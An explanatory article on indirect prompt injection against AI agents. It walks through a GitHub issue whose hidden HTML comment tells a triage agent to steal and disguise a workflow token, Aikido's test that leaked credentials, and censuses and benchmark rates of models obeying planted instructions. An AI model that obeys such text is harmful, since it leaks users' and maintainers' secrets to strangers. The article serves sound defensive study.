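# Treating what an AI agent reads as untrusted, and reviewing its unexpected actions

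## How text in a file can redirect an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads some material, takes an action through a tool, reads the result and picks its next action. The tool might be a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or an email account. People use agents to repair software, answer mail, compare products and sort incoming bug reports, and almost all of this work involves reading text written by strangers. Whoever wrote a web page, bug report or downloaded file can include instructions meant for the agent, and agents sometimes follow them.

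Security engineers therefore advise treating such material as untrusted, meaning that the agent may use it as information but should not follow instructions in it. How well a language model can keep to that rule depends on how it receives text.

### Once round the loop

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out its workings in detail. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to the README, the file that introduces a software project. An ordinary program, which engineers call the harness, puts that request at the end of a list. Earlier items on the list hold OpenAI's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, rules about permissions and the name of the current folder. The harness sends the list to a server, which turns it into one long sequence of tokens, integers that each stand for a fragment of text.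 (An access token, which is a kind of password, is a different thing.)

The model replies by generating new tokens, which form either a final answer for the user or a tool call, which specifies an action for the harness to carry out. In Bolin's example, the model generates a tool call for a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the printed text to the list and sends the whole list back to the model. Because the list now includes the README's text, the model can then generate a tool call for an edit. The loop continues until a reply contains no tool call.

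Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the text of the README remains in the model's input for the steps that follow. All the text a model is given at a step, whoever wrote it, is called its context. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example of how context accumulates in the documentation for its agent software. Asked to fix some failing tests, the agent runs the tests in its first round of tool calls, reads two files in the second, and edits one of them and reruns the tests in the third. Its fourth reply reports success. By then the context holds the test output and both files along with the user's one-line request.

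According to that documentation, control does not return to the developer's code between rounds, so text the agent reads in one round can change what it does in the next before anyone has looked, unless somebody has set up a check. When a long session fills the context, the software replaces older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. For example, the agent could lose a user's early instruction to leave a certain folder alone.

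### The request and the file arrive as the same kind of input

Developers do label the text that a model receives. In Codex, every item in the opening prompt has a role, and Bolin lists the roles in order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. Tool output is added to the prompt as a separate type of item. Other agents use similar markers, which are meant to get the model to use tool output as information without ever following instructions in it.

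But the labels are only more tokens in the sequence. A model gives them weight because it was trained to, and no separate mechanism enforces them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practice, but says "they do not create a hard security boundary".

A model can internally represent text as a user's words because it sounds like a user, even when the text is labeled as tool output. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* using probes, which are small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activations which role it has assigned to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical passages wrapped in different role labels, so that only the label could make a difference. Then they wrapped real user messages in the label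 for tool output, as if the messages had come from a web page. Across four models, the probes still gave these messages a 76 to 88 percent probability of being the user's own words, and never more than a 20 percent probability of being tool output.

Ye and colleagues then tested whether this confusion affected an agent's behaviour. They put one fixed command, to send a private file to an outside server, into web pages that the agent had to summarise, and varied only the wording around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2 percent of the time in the group where the probes rated the command least user-like, and 70 percent in the group where they rated it most user-like. These results support the proposed mechanism, but they don't show how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the wordings for this test. The probing covers only four models, of 20 to 120 billion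 parameters, and the largest commercial systems may differ.

### Indirect prompt injection

*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022 for a trick that Riley Goodside had just demonstrated. When asked to translate a passage, GPT-3 instead followed an instruction contained in the passage. It did so even when the prompt warned that the passage might contain directions designed to mislead.

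In most early cases, the person typing the trick text was also the person using the model, which limited the harm. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker can leave the text somewhere and wait for another person's system to retrieve it. They showed this with Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page the user had open in the Edge browser. Instructions on the page took effect even when the user could not see them.

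Indirect prompt injection is text that someone plants in outside content to make an agent do something its user did not ask for. Outside content is anything the agent reads that neither the user nor the operator (whoever set the agent up) wrote or checked. The attacker only needs a place to write that the agent will later read, and does not need a password or access to the victim's machine.

The text also doesn't have to look like a command to a machine. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. Most of it is routine office prose about restructuring materials and role descriptions. In the middle, it says the reader's assistant has full authorization to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system, at an address the sender supplied. In tests using one particular user request,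 for thorough research on the day's emails, the attack worked half the time.

### A bug report with a second reader

On 29 July 2026 someone opened issue 28575 in google-gemini/gemini-cli, the repository for Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, on the hosting site GitHub. A repository is a project's store of code and records. An issue is a public report of a bug or a request, and anyone with a GitHub account can file one. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, found this issue during a census of hidden text on GitHub.

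A maintainer who opened the page saw only an ordinary complaint that the program crashed on startup when the user's API key contained special characters.

Large projects receive more issues than their maintainers can comfortably sort, so this project gives part of the job to agents. Google's *Automation and triage processes* describes a bot that does an initial analysis of each issue and labels it as soon as someone creates it, and another agent that looks for duplicates. Such agents generally receive the raw text of an issue rather than the formatted page. The raw text of issue 28575 included an HTML comment, which browsers don't display, so the agent received text that the maintainer didn't see on the page.

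The hidden comment was written to look like a system maintenance notice. Its author addressed the duplicate-finding agent by its function, told it that it was now in a "maintenance verification mode", and gave it a single task for this run, supposedly a system integrity check. The agent was to run the check with its shell tool, which the author called by its real name. Nakibly and Babo infer from such names that an attacker has read the project's workflow files.

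The command would have read the workflow's access token instead of checking integrity. A workflow is a series of automated steps that GitHub runs when some event occurs, and the token is a credential, like a password or key, that lets its holder act on the repository as that workflow. The command would then have re-encoded the token and saved it as a variable for later steps of the same workflow. GitHub automatically blanks out known secrets in its logs, and the token was to be re-encoded so that GitHub would not recognize it. The variable's name resembled the agent's normal output, a list of duplicate issues. Any later step that printed or posted that supposed list would have published the token.

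A new issue triggers the workflow, and the harness gives the agent its task and the issue's text. If the model treats the comment as part of its instructions, it next outputs a tool call for the shell. The harness runs the command, as it is designed to, and adds the result to the context. The agent might then still give a good answer about duplicates.

Nakibly and Babo report no theft from this issue, and they did not observe Google's agent handling it. They replayed the attack offline with imitation tools, taking a single response from each of five current models, and none carried it out. The comment was still in place on 10 November 2026.

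An earlier test on the same project succeeded. *PromptPwnd* (Daelman, 2025) describes how the security firm Aikido made a private copy of the Gemini CLI repository, loaded it with test credentials, and filed an issue containing instructions disguised as an extra part of the project's GEMINI.md, an instruction file that a coding agent loads and follows automatically. The triage agent edited the issue to include the test credentials, where anyone could have read them if the repository had been public. Google fixed the flaw within four days of the report. Aikido sells tools for finding such flaws, so its broader claims about the industry call for some caution, but its account of this test is specific and Google acted on it.

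### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers have met a similar problem with SQL, the language software uses to send commands to a database. In the 2000s, many websites built those commands by pasting a visitor's input into the middle of an SQL statement. Willison gives the classic example of a site that asks for a username. The visitor types a fragment of SQL that ends the site's command and starts another, which deletes the table of users. The database executes both because it receives them as one string of valid SQL.

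Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer sends the command with a placeholder for the username and sends the username separately. The database engine then treats the username only as a value, never as a command, whatever characters it contains. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing architecture.

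In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warns against the comparison because security staff who know SQL injection tend to assume that prompt injection can be fixed in a similar way. A database engine executes instructions and stores data, so a safeguard can keep the two separate. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Developers can train it to favour instructions, or mark which passages are data, but the model has no inherent distinction between the two.

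Aikido's test on the Gemini CLI copy shows the difference between the two problems. The workflow's developers had passed the issue's title and body through environment variables, a standard precaution that stops a shell from executing a stranger's text as a command. Daelman notes that this protected the shell but the model still received the full text.

David C writes that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix the problem the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. Some researchers are looking for a firmer separation inside the model. Ye and colleagues, for example, leave open whether different design and training could make a model keep track of where text came from. For now, people running agents have no setting that protects a prompt the way a parameterised query protects a database.

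### The confused deputy, and what an attacker needs

David C suggests comparing the problem instead to an older class of flaw called the confused deputy. The deputy is a program that has its own privileges and acts on requests from others. It becomes confused when someone who lacks those privileges gets it to use them on their behalf.

Issue 28575 closely fits this pattern. Whoever filed it could not read the project's access token or run commands in its workflow, but the agent, which would read whatever a stranger posted, could potentially do both. This arrangement is common. *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on automated workflows, describes agents that read issues from anonymous users, hold a repository token and a shell, and can post public comments. A developer can usually fix a confused deputy in a conventional program by making the program check whose authority is behind each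 request. An agent cannot reliably make that check because a passage can easily pass for the user's words, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". On this view, anyone assessing an agent should ask what the worst outcome would be if an attacker could use its tools directly.

OpenAI breaks that question down with two terms from conventional security engineering. A source is a place where an attacker can influence the agent. A sink is an action that does harm if someone misdirects it, such as sending data to a third party or following a link. An attacker needs both. A hostile web page achieves little against an agent that can only write a summary for its user, although the summary may be wrong. A powerful tool poses less of this danger when no stranger's text can reach the agent that can use it.

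In issue 28575, the source was the body of the issue, which was open to anyone with an account. The sink had two parts. The first was a shell command that could read the token and save it as a variable, which alone would have left the token inside the workflow. The second was any later step that would print or post the variable. Exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it, required both parts, so a workflow that withheld the token from the agent or never published the variable would have stopped the attack, even with the hidden comment in the agent's context. Aikido's version needed only one sink, because the agent had permission to edit an issue and could publish that way. In the office email that OpenAI reproduces, the source was the user's inbox, which anyone who knows the address can write to, and the sink was a request to a web address the sender chose.

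## How common hostile content is and how often it works

Text planted to misdirect an agent does harm only if the agent reads it and then obeys it. Researchers have measured separately how common such text is and how often agents obey it. Counts show that attacks are rare and unevenly spread. In tests, the rate of obedience ranged from zero to over 90 percent, depending on the model and on what the testers let the attacker do.

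### Counting attacks on GitHub

Issue 28575, the bug report with a command hidden in it, is one of 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found in their census. They collected every public issue and pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million items. They took roughly 48 million more, including comments, from a public archive, with some dating back to August 2025. They searched all 142.7 million items for text hidden in HTML comments and, after filtering out routine software markers, found some in about 4.9 million.

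Most of that text had nothing to do with AI. One language model screened it and a second rechecked what the first had flagged, which left 13,141 items. In 7,890 of these, the hidden text came entirely from the project's own template, the form that GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request. The researchers set those aside, reviewed the other 5,251 by hand, and found 2,281 in which somebody had addressed hidden text to an AI agent.

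Only 43 of the 2,281 findings were attacks, or one in 3.3 million of the items scanned. Nakibly and Babo define an attack as text meant to make another party's agent act against that party. Two thirds of the findings were notes that projects left for their own agents, such as a hidden claim on an issue so that other agents would leave it alone. Another 374 steered what an AI wrote, and 43 of those were requests for an AI reviewer to write in Japanese. The remaining 345 were defensive, such as a line in one project's form telling agents not to edit the section meant for a human.

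Of the 43 attacks, 39 were in issues and four in pull requests. Most targeted agents that maintainers run themselves: 17 were aimed at a triage agent, five at an agent inside an automated build-and-test workflow, and two at a code reviewer. The other 19 were aimed at any agent that read them. In nine cases the attacker used the real names of the target's tools or output fields.

The most common goal was to obtain secrets. Nineteen attacks tried this, typically by asking the agent to print its environment variables or send a token to an outside address. Sixteen tried to get the agent to do a side job. Eleven of these came from one account, which filed the same issue in eleven of its own repositories. The issue required any agent that took on the work to star all the account's projects first. Another of the sixteen asked for a new command in a small Discord game, with hidden text asking that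 the command also give the requester a million points and that the agent keep this secret during review. The last eight attacks tried to forge an agent's verdict. One, in a Microsoft project, posed as an internal note saying that the issue had already passed review, and told the triage agent which values to output.

The screening models were poor at telling attacks from other content. The second model labelled 1,019 of the manually reviewed items as attacks, but only 32 were. Most of the rest were false positives, and 101 were projects' instructions to their own agents, which can sound as commanding as an attack. The model also gave 11 real attacks a milder label.

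With attacks this rare, even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless item in 10,000. Over 142.7 million items, it would raise about 14,000 false alarms, compared with at most 43 real attacks. Counting a classifier's alarms will therefore greatly overestimate the number of attacks, and a project that scans its own incoming issues can expect the same problem.

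The census also misses attacks, so Nakibly and Babo call their counts lower bounds. It covers only hidden text, so it would not have counted the office email that worked on ChatGPT, whose instructions were in plain view. It excludes code and instruction files, where a poisoned repository would carry its text. The reviewers also could not recover attacks that the screening models had missed.

Some of the 43 may have been the work of security researchers, since six sent their data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack ran. The census counts them anyway because such a service can also receive real secrets. The accounts were mostly well established, with a median age of 2.8 years among those that still exist.

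### The open web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and co-authors, 2026) counts prompt injections on web pages. The researchers searched part of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches, partly in groups and partly one by one. Across 1.2 billion addresses, they found 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The paper's total of about 15,300 instances also includes some 3,300 from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, which the researchers queried for the phrases directly.

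That is far more frequent than attacks on GitHub, but much of this text is meant to obstruct or deter automated visitors. In the full set, 8,469 instances were meant to make the reading system produce nonsense, and the most common wording was a request for random numbers. About 4,100 contained objections to the reuse of personal information or copyrighted work, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots. One instance can belong to several categories. In the Common Crawl portion, the site's operator wrote about four fifths of the instances.

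Thirteen instances were attempts to extract data, and nine of those targeted only the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Another 157 were attempts to inject commands, such as one to delete a database table. The 1,521 instances of reputation manipulation may matter more for an agent that compares products or screens job applicants. These are instructions to recommend a product, give only positive reviews or treat one page as the authoritative source, and they can distort an answer without any dangerous tool call.

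Searching for stock phrases misses attacks that are worded differently. When Nakibly and Babo tried a similar phrase list on a month of GitHub text, 116 of the 123 candidates left after filtering were false positives, many of them ordinary English that happened to match or people discussing prompt injection. A search of Common Crawl would also miss any site that shows its attack only to AI agents and serves the crawler a clean page.

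Less is known about criminal use. Khodayari and Acharya cite a Google analysis that found 32 percent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. They also cite a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks on cases in its own internet traffic data. Neither source gives a rate for the public web, so the 32 percent rise could be from a very small base. The GitHub census can't separate criminals from researchers and bounty hunters. The two large counts measure only what people planted, not how many agents obeyed or what anyone lost.

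### How often an agent would meet an attack

At the GitHub census's rate of one attack in 3.3 million items, an agent that reads 10,000 average items a day, or 3.65 million a year, would meet roughly 1.1 attacks a year. If attacks arrived at random, it would have about a two in three chance of meeting at least one in a given year. An agent that reads 100 items a day would meet one about every 90 years on average.

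But attackers choose their targets, and 19 of the 43 attacks (44 percent) were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, a search software company. Google's Gemini CLI alone received four between 7 March and 19 August 2026. GitHub numbers everything filed in a repository in one sequence, and the four attacks ran from number 21573 to number 28901, which is four in about 7,300 items, or one in 1,800. Starting and ending the count at an attack exaggerates the rate somewhat, but the rate is still more than a thousand times the average.

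The average is probably too high for most other projects, because 11 of the remaining 24 attacks were the bait issues that one account filed in its own repositories. Nakibly and Babo also checked the README files of 250,000 newly created repositories and found no attacks. Among the two million most-starred repositories, they found four attacks, two of which were copies. In one, the project's lead developer had included encoded text telling any language model that read it to buy the project's own tokens.

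On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. Closing an issue doesn't remove its text, so an agent searching old reports for duplicates can read an attack months after someone posted it.

None of these rates applies to email. An attacker who writes to a company's support address has chosen which agent will read the message, and the frequency of attacks on GitHub doesn't show how often that happens.

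### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Its meaning depends heavily on what the attacker is allowed to do.

In a fixed test, researchers collect the attacks in advance and run the same ones against every model. This makes models easy to compare, but a model that resists every attack in the set can still fail against a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 warns that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security". In an adaptive test, the attacker, who may be a person or a program, revises the attack after seeing how the model responds.

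Researchers can also give either kind of attacker more than one try. If every try had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works 3 percent of the time would then have about a 37 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 15 tries. Attack success rates for the same model can therefore differ widely between a test that counts single tries and one that counts whether any of 15 tries succeeded.

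### Replaying attacks from the wild

Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks offline, including issue 28575, against the same five models, three from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. This was a fixed test with a single try, and each model played the kind of agent the attack targeted. The researchers repeated every run with the HTML comments removed to tell which actions the hidden text had caused.

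Four of the models never carried out an attack. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, carried out all or part of eight, or 19 percent. In an attack from OpenAI's Codex repository, it contacted the attacker's address and printed environment variables. It complied with four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Luna was the smallest and fastest model in the test, and projects tend to choose such models for agents that run on every new issue.

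Combined with the encounter rate, this suggests that an agent running on Luna and reading 10,000 average items a day would obey about one attack every five years. The estimate is crude because the researchers used their own short prompts instead of the projects' real ones and judged multi-step attacks by the first step alone.

An attack can also do damage by making the agent stop. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, so the attack failed, but the issue went unsorted. In six runs it gave no answer even after the researchers had removed the hidden text, which suggests that something in the visible report caused it to stop.

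Khodayari and Acharya tested 100 of the injections they had found on the web by asking 13 models to summarise the pages. Across all models, the injection was followed in 3.9 percent of runs when the page was supplied as plain text and 1.1 percent when it was supplied as HTML. Small models followed it in 8 percent of plain-text runs. HTML includes the markup that hides a passage, and a harness that strips a page down to plain text removes that clue. Part of the drop with HTML came from failed runs, because a fifth of the HTML runs ended in errors, generally when the page was too long for the model. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

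### Trajectory Labs' test of Claude Code and Codex

People who plant text on GitHub or the web seldom know which model will read it. Professional testers can write stronger attacks. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 72 scenarios it had withheld from Anthropic. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or a fraudulent payment. The company ran each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts per model and setting.

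Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). No attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, where software checks each action before it runs. Attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, succeeded 5.83 percent of the time in Codex's Auto-review mode, which also checks actions, and 19.03 percent of the time in Codex's Full Access mode.

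Even with zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4 percent, with 95 percent confidence, if all the attempts were independent. But ten runs of one scenario are not really independent, and counting each scenario only once raises that limit to about 4 percent.

The test also shows less about auto mode than the zero successful attacks suggest, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, leaving auto mode almost nothing to stop. With the checks switched off, attacks succeeded against the models 0.09 percent of the time on average, which would be about two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The effect of review is clearer in Codex, where it cut successful attacks by more than two thirds.

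The attacks had been tuned on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic points out that they were therefore new to every model in the results, but this also means nobody had adapted an attack to the models that scored zero. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, without the protections built into either company's browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published, so the Codex figures may already have been out of date.

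### Gray Swan and the laboratories' own figures

Gray Swan, an AI security company, built a benchmark with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. Competition participants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tools. The benchmark keeps 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. The attacks are fixed, but the results show the chance of success over repeated tries.

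Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2 percent of single tries and 2.0 percent of the time within 15 tries. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1 percent and 20.0 percent. If tries were independent, Sol's 3.1 percent would have grown to about 38 percent over 15 tries. The lower figure suggests that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and that extra tries against the hard ones add few successes. Attackers succeeded more often against the smaller GPT-5.6 models, reaching 30.4 percent for Terra and 43.9 percent for Luna within 15 tries. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others as their makers offer them to the public, so the difference in safeguards does not favour Claude.

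Shade, an automated, adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, after practising on them with earlier models. Against Opus 5, 0.56 percent of its attempts succeeded, but it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic added software that inspects incoming text for injections, the figures fell to 0.18 percent of attempts and 4 scenarios. Anthropic notes that real attackers rarely know the target's setup so well, and that each further attempt makes it more likely that someone notices.

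More recent models resist attacks better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5 percent within 15 tries, with safeguards on, for a larger Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 27.0 percent on this set and 20.0 percent on the smaller one, so the larger set seems to be harder. Astra's 8.5 percent is therefore not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0 percent. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, as its most robust model to date on the Gray Swan benchmark.

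### PromptArmor's benchmark

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* covers newer models from more companies, including Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, planted attacks in long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. It based the attacks on ones its researchers had discovered. The attackers' goals included stealing data and installing ransomware.

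Every model on the list failed at least some of the time. Attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon in 2.4 percent of cases, Gemini 4 Argon in 4.3 percent, GPT-6 Astra in 7.6 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 in 10.0 percent. Grok 4.5 from xAI, at the bottom of the list, failed in 91.4 percent. The four leading models have wide margins of error, from about 2 to 4 percentage points. The gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 is large enough to separate them, but several of the closer rankings could easily be chance.

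Claude Opus 5 also scored 10.0 percent, although Gray Swan's attackers reached only 2.0 percent against it with three times as many tries. PromptArmor argues that existing benchmarks use simplified tasks and outdated attacks that no longer work on the best models, and it set out to find attacks that do. PromptArmor sells protection, so it has a commercial interest in finding them. Even so, the result fits Anthropic's warning that a low score on one fixed set of attacks does not guarantee a low score on another.

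### Why the results differ

GPT-5.6 Sol has taken more of these tests than most models, and its scores range from 3 to 52 percent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports some of these scores, from OpenAI's in-house test. The highest score comes from an experiment in which OpenAI placed the model near a simulated message board full of improper instructions and repeatedly revised the setup to draw out bad behaviour. GPT-6 Astra followed none of those instructions.

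| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What the figure counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks (Anthropic) | Single tries | 3.1% |
| OpenAI's in-house indirect attacks (TechRepublic) | Average over attempts | 3.77% |
| Trajectory Labs, Auto-review (Anthropic) | Share of 720 attempts | 5.83% |
| Trajectory Labs, Full Access (Anthropic) | Share of 720 attempts | 19.03% |
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks (Anthropic) | Any success within 15 tries | 20.0% |
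| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks (OpenAI) | Any success within 15 tries | 27.0% |
| Enterprise tasks (PromptArmor) | Share of test cases | 33.3% |
| Simulated message board (OpenAI) | Share of runs that followed the instructions | 52% |

Some of the variation in these figures comes from how they were counted. The two figures from the smaller Gray Swan set are for the same model and attacks, and differ only in the number of tries. The two Trajectory Labs figures differ because of safeguards.

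Results also depend on where the attacks come from. OpenAI's in-house test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that the company also uses to train its models. The smallest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, did best at 2.94 percent, followed by Terra at 3.32 percent and Sol at 3.77 percent. The order was reversed on Gray Swan's attacks, which people found in a competition. One possible explanation is that training against GPT-Red teaches a small model to resist GPT-Red's style of attack but helps it less against attacks from other sources.

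The kind of task can also reverse a ranking of models. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 tries 2.6 percent of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic also tested both models in a web browser, without safeguards, using attacks by professional testers. In that test, 29.7 percent of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.93 percent against Sonnet 5. With auto mode on, none succeeded against either model.

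The most useful figure for someone running an agent comes from a test that resembles their own setup, with the same kind of task, the same safeguards and a model of similar size. The test should also allow as many tries as an attacker would have. A stranger can easily file fifteen issues or send fifteen emails, so for an agent that reads either one, the attack success rate within 15 tries is usually more relevant than the rate for a single try.

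## The argument for suspicion and the objections to it

Most files are harmless, and the best current models resist most of the attacks that testers try on them. Advice to treat all outside content as untrusted therefore needs an argument that holds even when attacks are rare. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Strangers can write where agents read.
2. The user cannot tell in advance which file is hostile.
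3. The model may obey a hostile file.
4. The agent has powers worth stealing.
5. So outside content should have no authority over the agent by default.

### Testing the premises

Strangers can write to public issue trackers, inboxes and web pages. They can also get text into material that looks like a project's own documentation. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do this: publish a repository with a poisoned README and promote it, slip the text into a popular project through a pull request, or alter the documentation of a widely used library that other files link to. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) goes further and argues that any agent that reads untrusted content will eventually meet instructions from someone other than its operator. That could take decades for an agent that reads little, but the premise only requires that strangers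 be able to put text where the agent might read it. The premise fails for an agent that reads only files its operator wrote.

Users often can't check a file in advance, because the agent finds it partway through a task. Even when they can, reading it may not help. Kao and colleagues gave 15 people at a European university three READMEs each, all containing planted instructions to leak private data, and asked which sentences needed clarifying, revising or removing. In the 45 reviews, nobody identified the planted instructions as suspicious, and in 40 percent the reader complained only about grammar or awkward phrasing. The researchers deliberately left security out of the question, so the result shows what people miss in ordinary reading. A reviewer looking for attacks would probably do better, at least when the text is visible on the page.

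The evidence on how often models obey planted instructions has changed quickly. In the same study, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, now an old model, followed planted README steps and sent a private file to an outside server up to 85 percent of the time. Rates for newer models are mostly far lower, though every model on PromptArmor's list still failed sometimes. The premise is only that the model *may* obey, and nobody can yet rule that out for a model with no built-in separation between instructions and data.

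Users have the most direct control over what the agent is able to do. When Kao and colleagues tried the attack on another agent, OpenDevin, it followed the attacker's instructions, finding the right file and issuing the exact command to copy it to the attacker's server. The command failed because OpenDevin was running in a sandbox (an environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach) that blocked outbound traffic.

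### A rule about authority

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if withholding authority from outside content does less harm than it prevents. It usually does little harm, because the agent can still use the content as information. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who shows Claude an email with instructions in it. Claude should treat the presence of those instructions as a fact about the email, and decide what to do from the user's own request.

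OpenAI has a similar rule. An early version of its Model Spec, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, requires models to treat any instructions in file attachments and tool outputs as information. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the specification. Both companies' documents set out goals, and a user can't assume that an agent will always meet them.

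Most files are not hostile, and the argument for suspicion doesn't imply that they are. The GitHub census found 43 attacks in 142.7 million items. Someone who believed that most files were hostile would have to stop their agent from reading bug reports. Under a rule about authority, the agent can read every bug report, but the reason for each action has to come from the user's request. If someone files a bug report asking the reader to post the project's password, a maintainer doesn't need to work out whether that person is malicious, because reporters have no right to give that order.

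An agent can also believe what it reads in a good reference manual while taking instructions only from the user, because a source can be accurate without having authority over the agent. Anthropic says that Claude might reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool while being sceptical of an unreliable website.

### Attacks are rare

Even if all of this is true, whether precautions are worthwhile depends on how often the agent meets attacks, how often it obeys them, how much harm a successful attack does, and how burdensome the precautions are.

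The table below compares two projects, using assumed inputs chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The busy project's agent sorts public bug reports and encounters four attacks a year. The quiet project's agent reads 100 average GitHub items a day and, at the census's rate, encounters an attack about once every 90 years. A successful attack costs either project $200,000, mostly for replacing stolen credentials and checking past releases for tampering.

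| | Busy project | Quiet project |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks met per year (assumed) | 4 | 0.011 |
| Chance of obeying each attack (assumed) | 2% | 2% |
| Loss from one success (assumed) | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $16,000 | $44 |
| Saving if precautions prevent 90% of it (assumed) | $14,400 | $40 |
| Cost of precautions per year (assumed) | $2,000 | $2,000 |

On these numbers, the precautions break even at about one attack every 22 months, so the busy project should clearly pay for them and the quiet project should not. The objection is therefore right about expensive precautions for agents that strangers seldom reach. A saving of $40 a year would still justify a few minutes' work, such as removing a password that the agent never uses.

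The busy project would have only about an 8 percent chance of a successful attack each year. After several years without one, its precautions could easily look like wasted money, even though they were worth buying.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the agent obeyed 20 percent of attacks, close to GPT-5.6 Luna's 19 percent on the replayed GitHub attacks, the break-even point would move to one attack every 18 years. The quiet project's encounter rate is also an average for hidden text on GitHub, so it would be far too low if somebody targeted that project. Finally, a company that could not survive losing $200,000 has reason to pay more than its expected loss for protection, as people do when they insure their houses.

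### Better models will remove the need

Models have become much harder to misdirect, and Gray Swan's attackers succeeded in only 0.2 percent of single attempts against Claude Opus 5. If the trend continues, precautions might become unnecessary.

Earlier defences also scored well before anyone tried seriously to break them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by a user to get a model to break its own rules. For most of these defences, the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence. One method used a language model to rewrite an attack repeatedly, building on the versions that worked best. Success rates rose above 90 percent for most of the defences.

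One defense, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Another, spotlighting, uses special markers to help the model tell trusted from untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against these two defenses, but the search program succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2 percent with fixed attacks to 96 percent with the search program. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded in 69 percent, and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

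These attackers had large computing budgets, and some could see the defence's confidence scores. The defences were mostly research projects on models that are now old, so 90 percent is not an estimate of how often attacks on current products would succeed. But the low success rates of known attacks gave almost no indication of how the defences would handle new ones. Some recent gains have held up under a harder test. Opus 5 resisted nearly every attempt by the adaptive tool Shade, although repeated attempts still succeeded in about a third of the scenarios.

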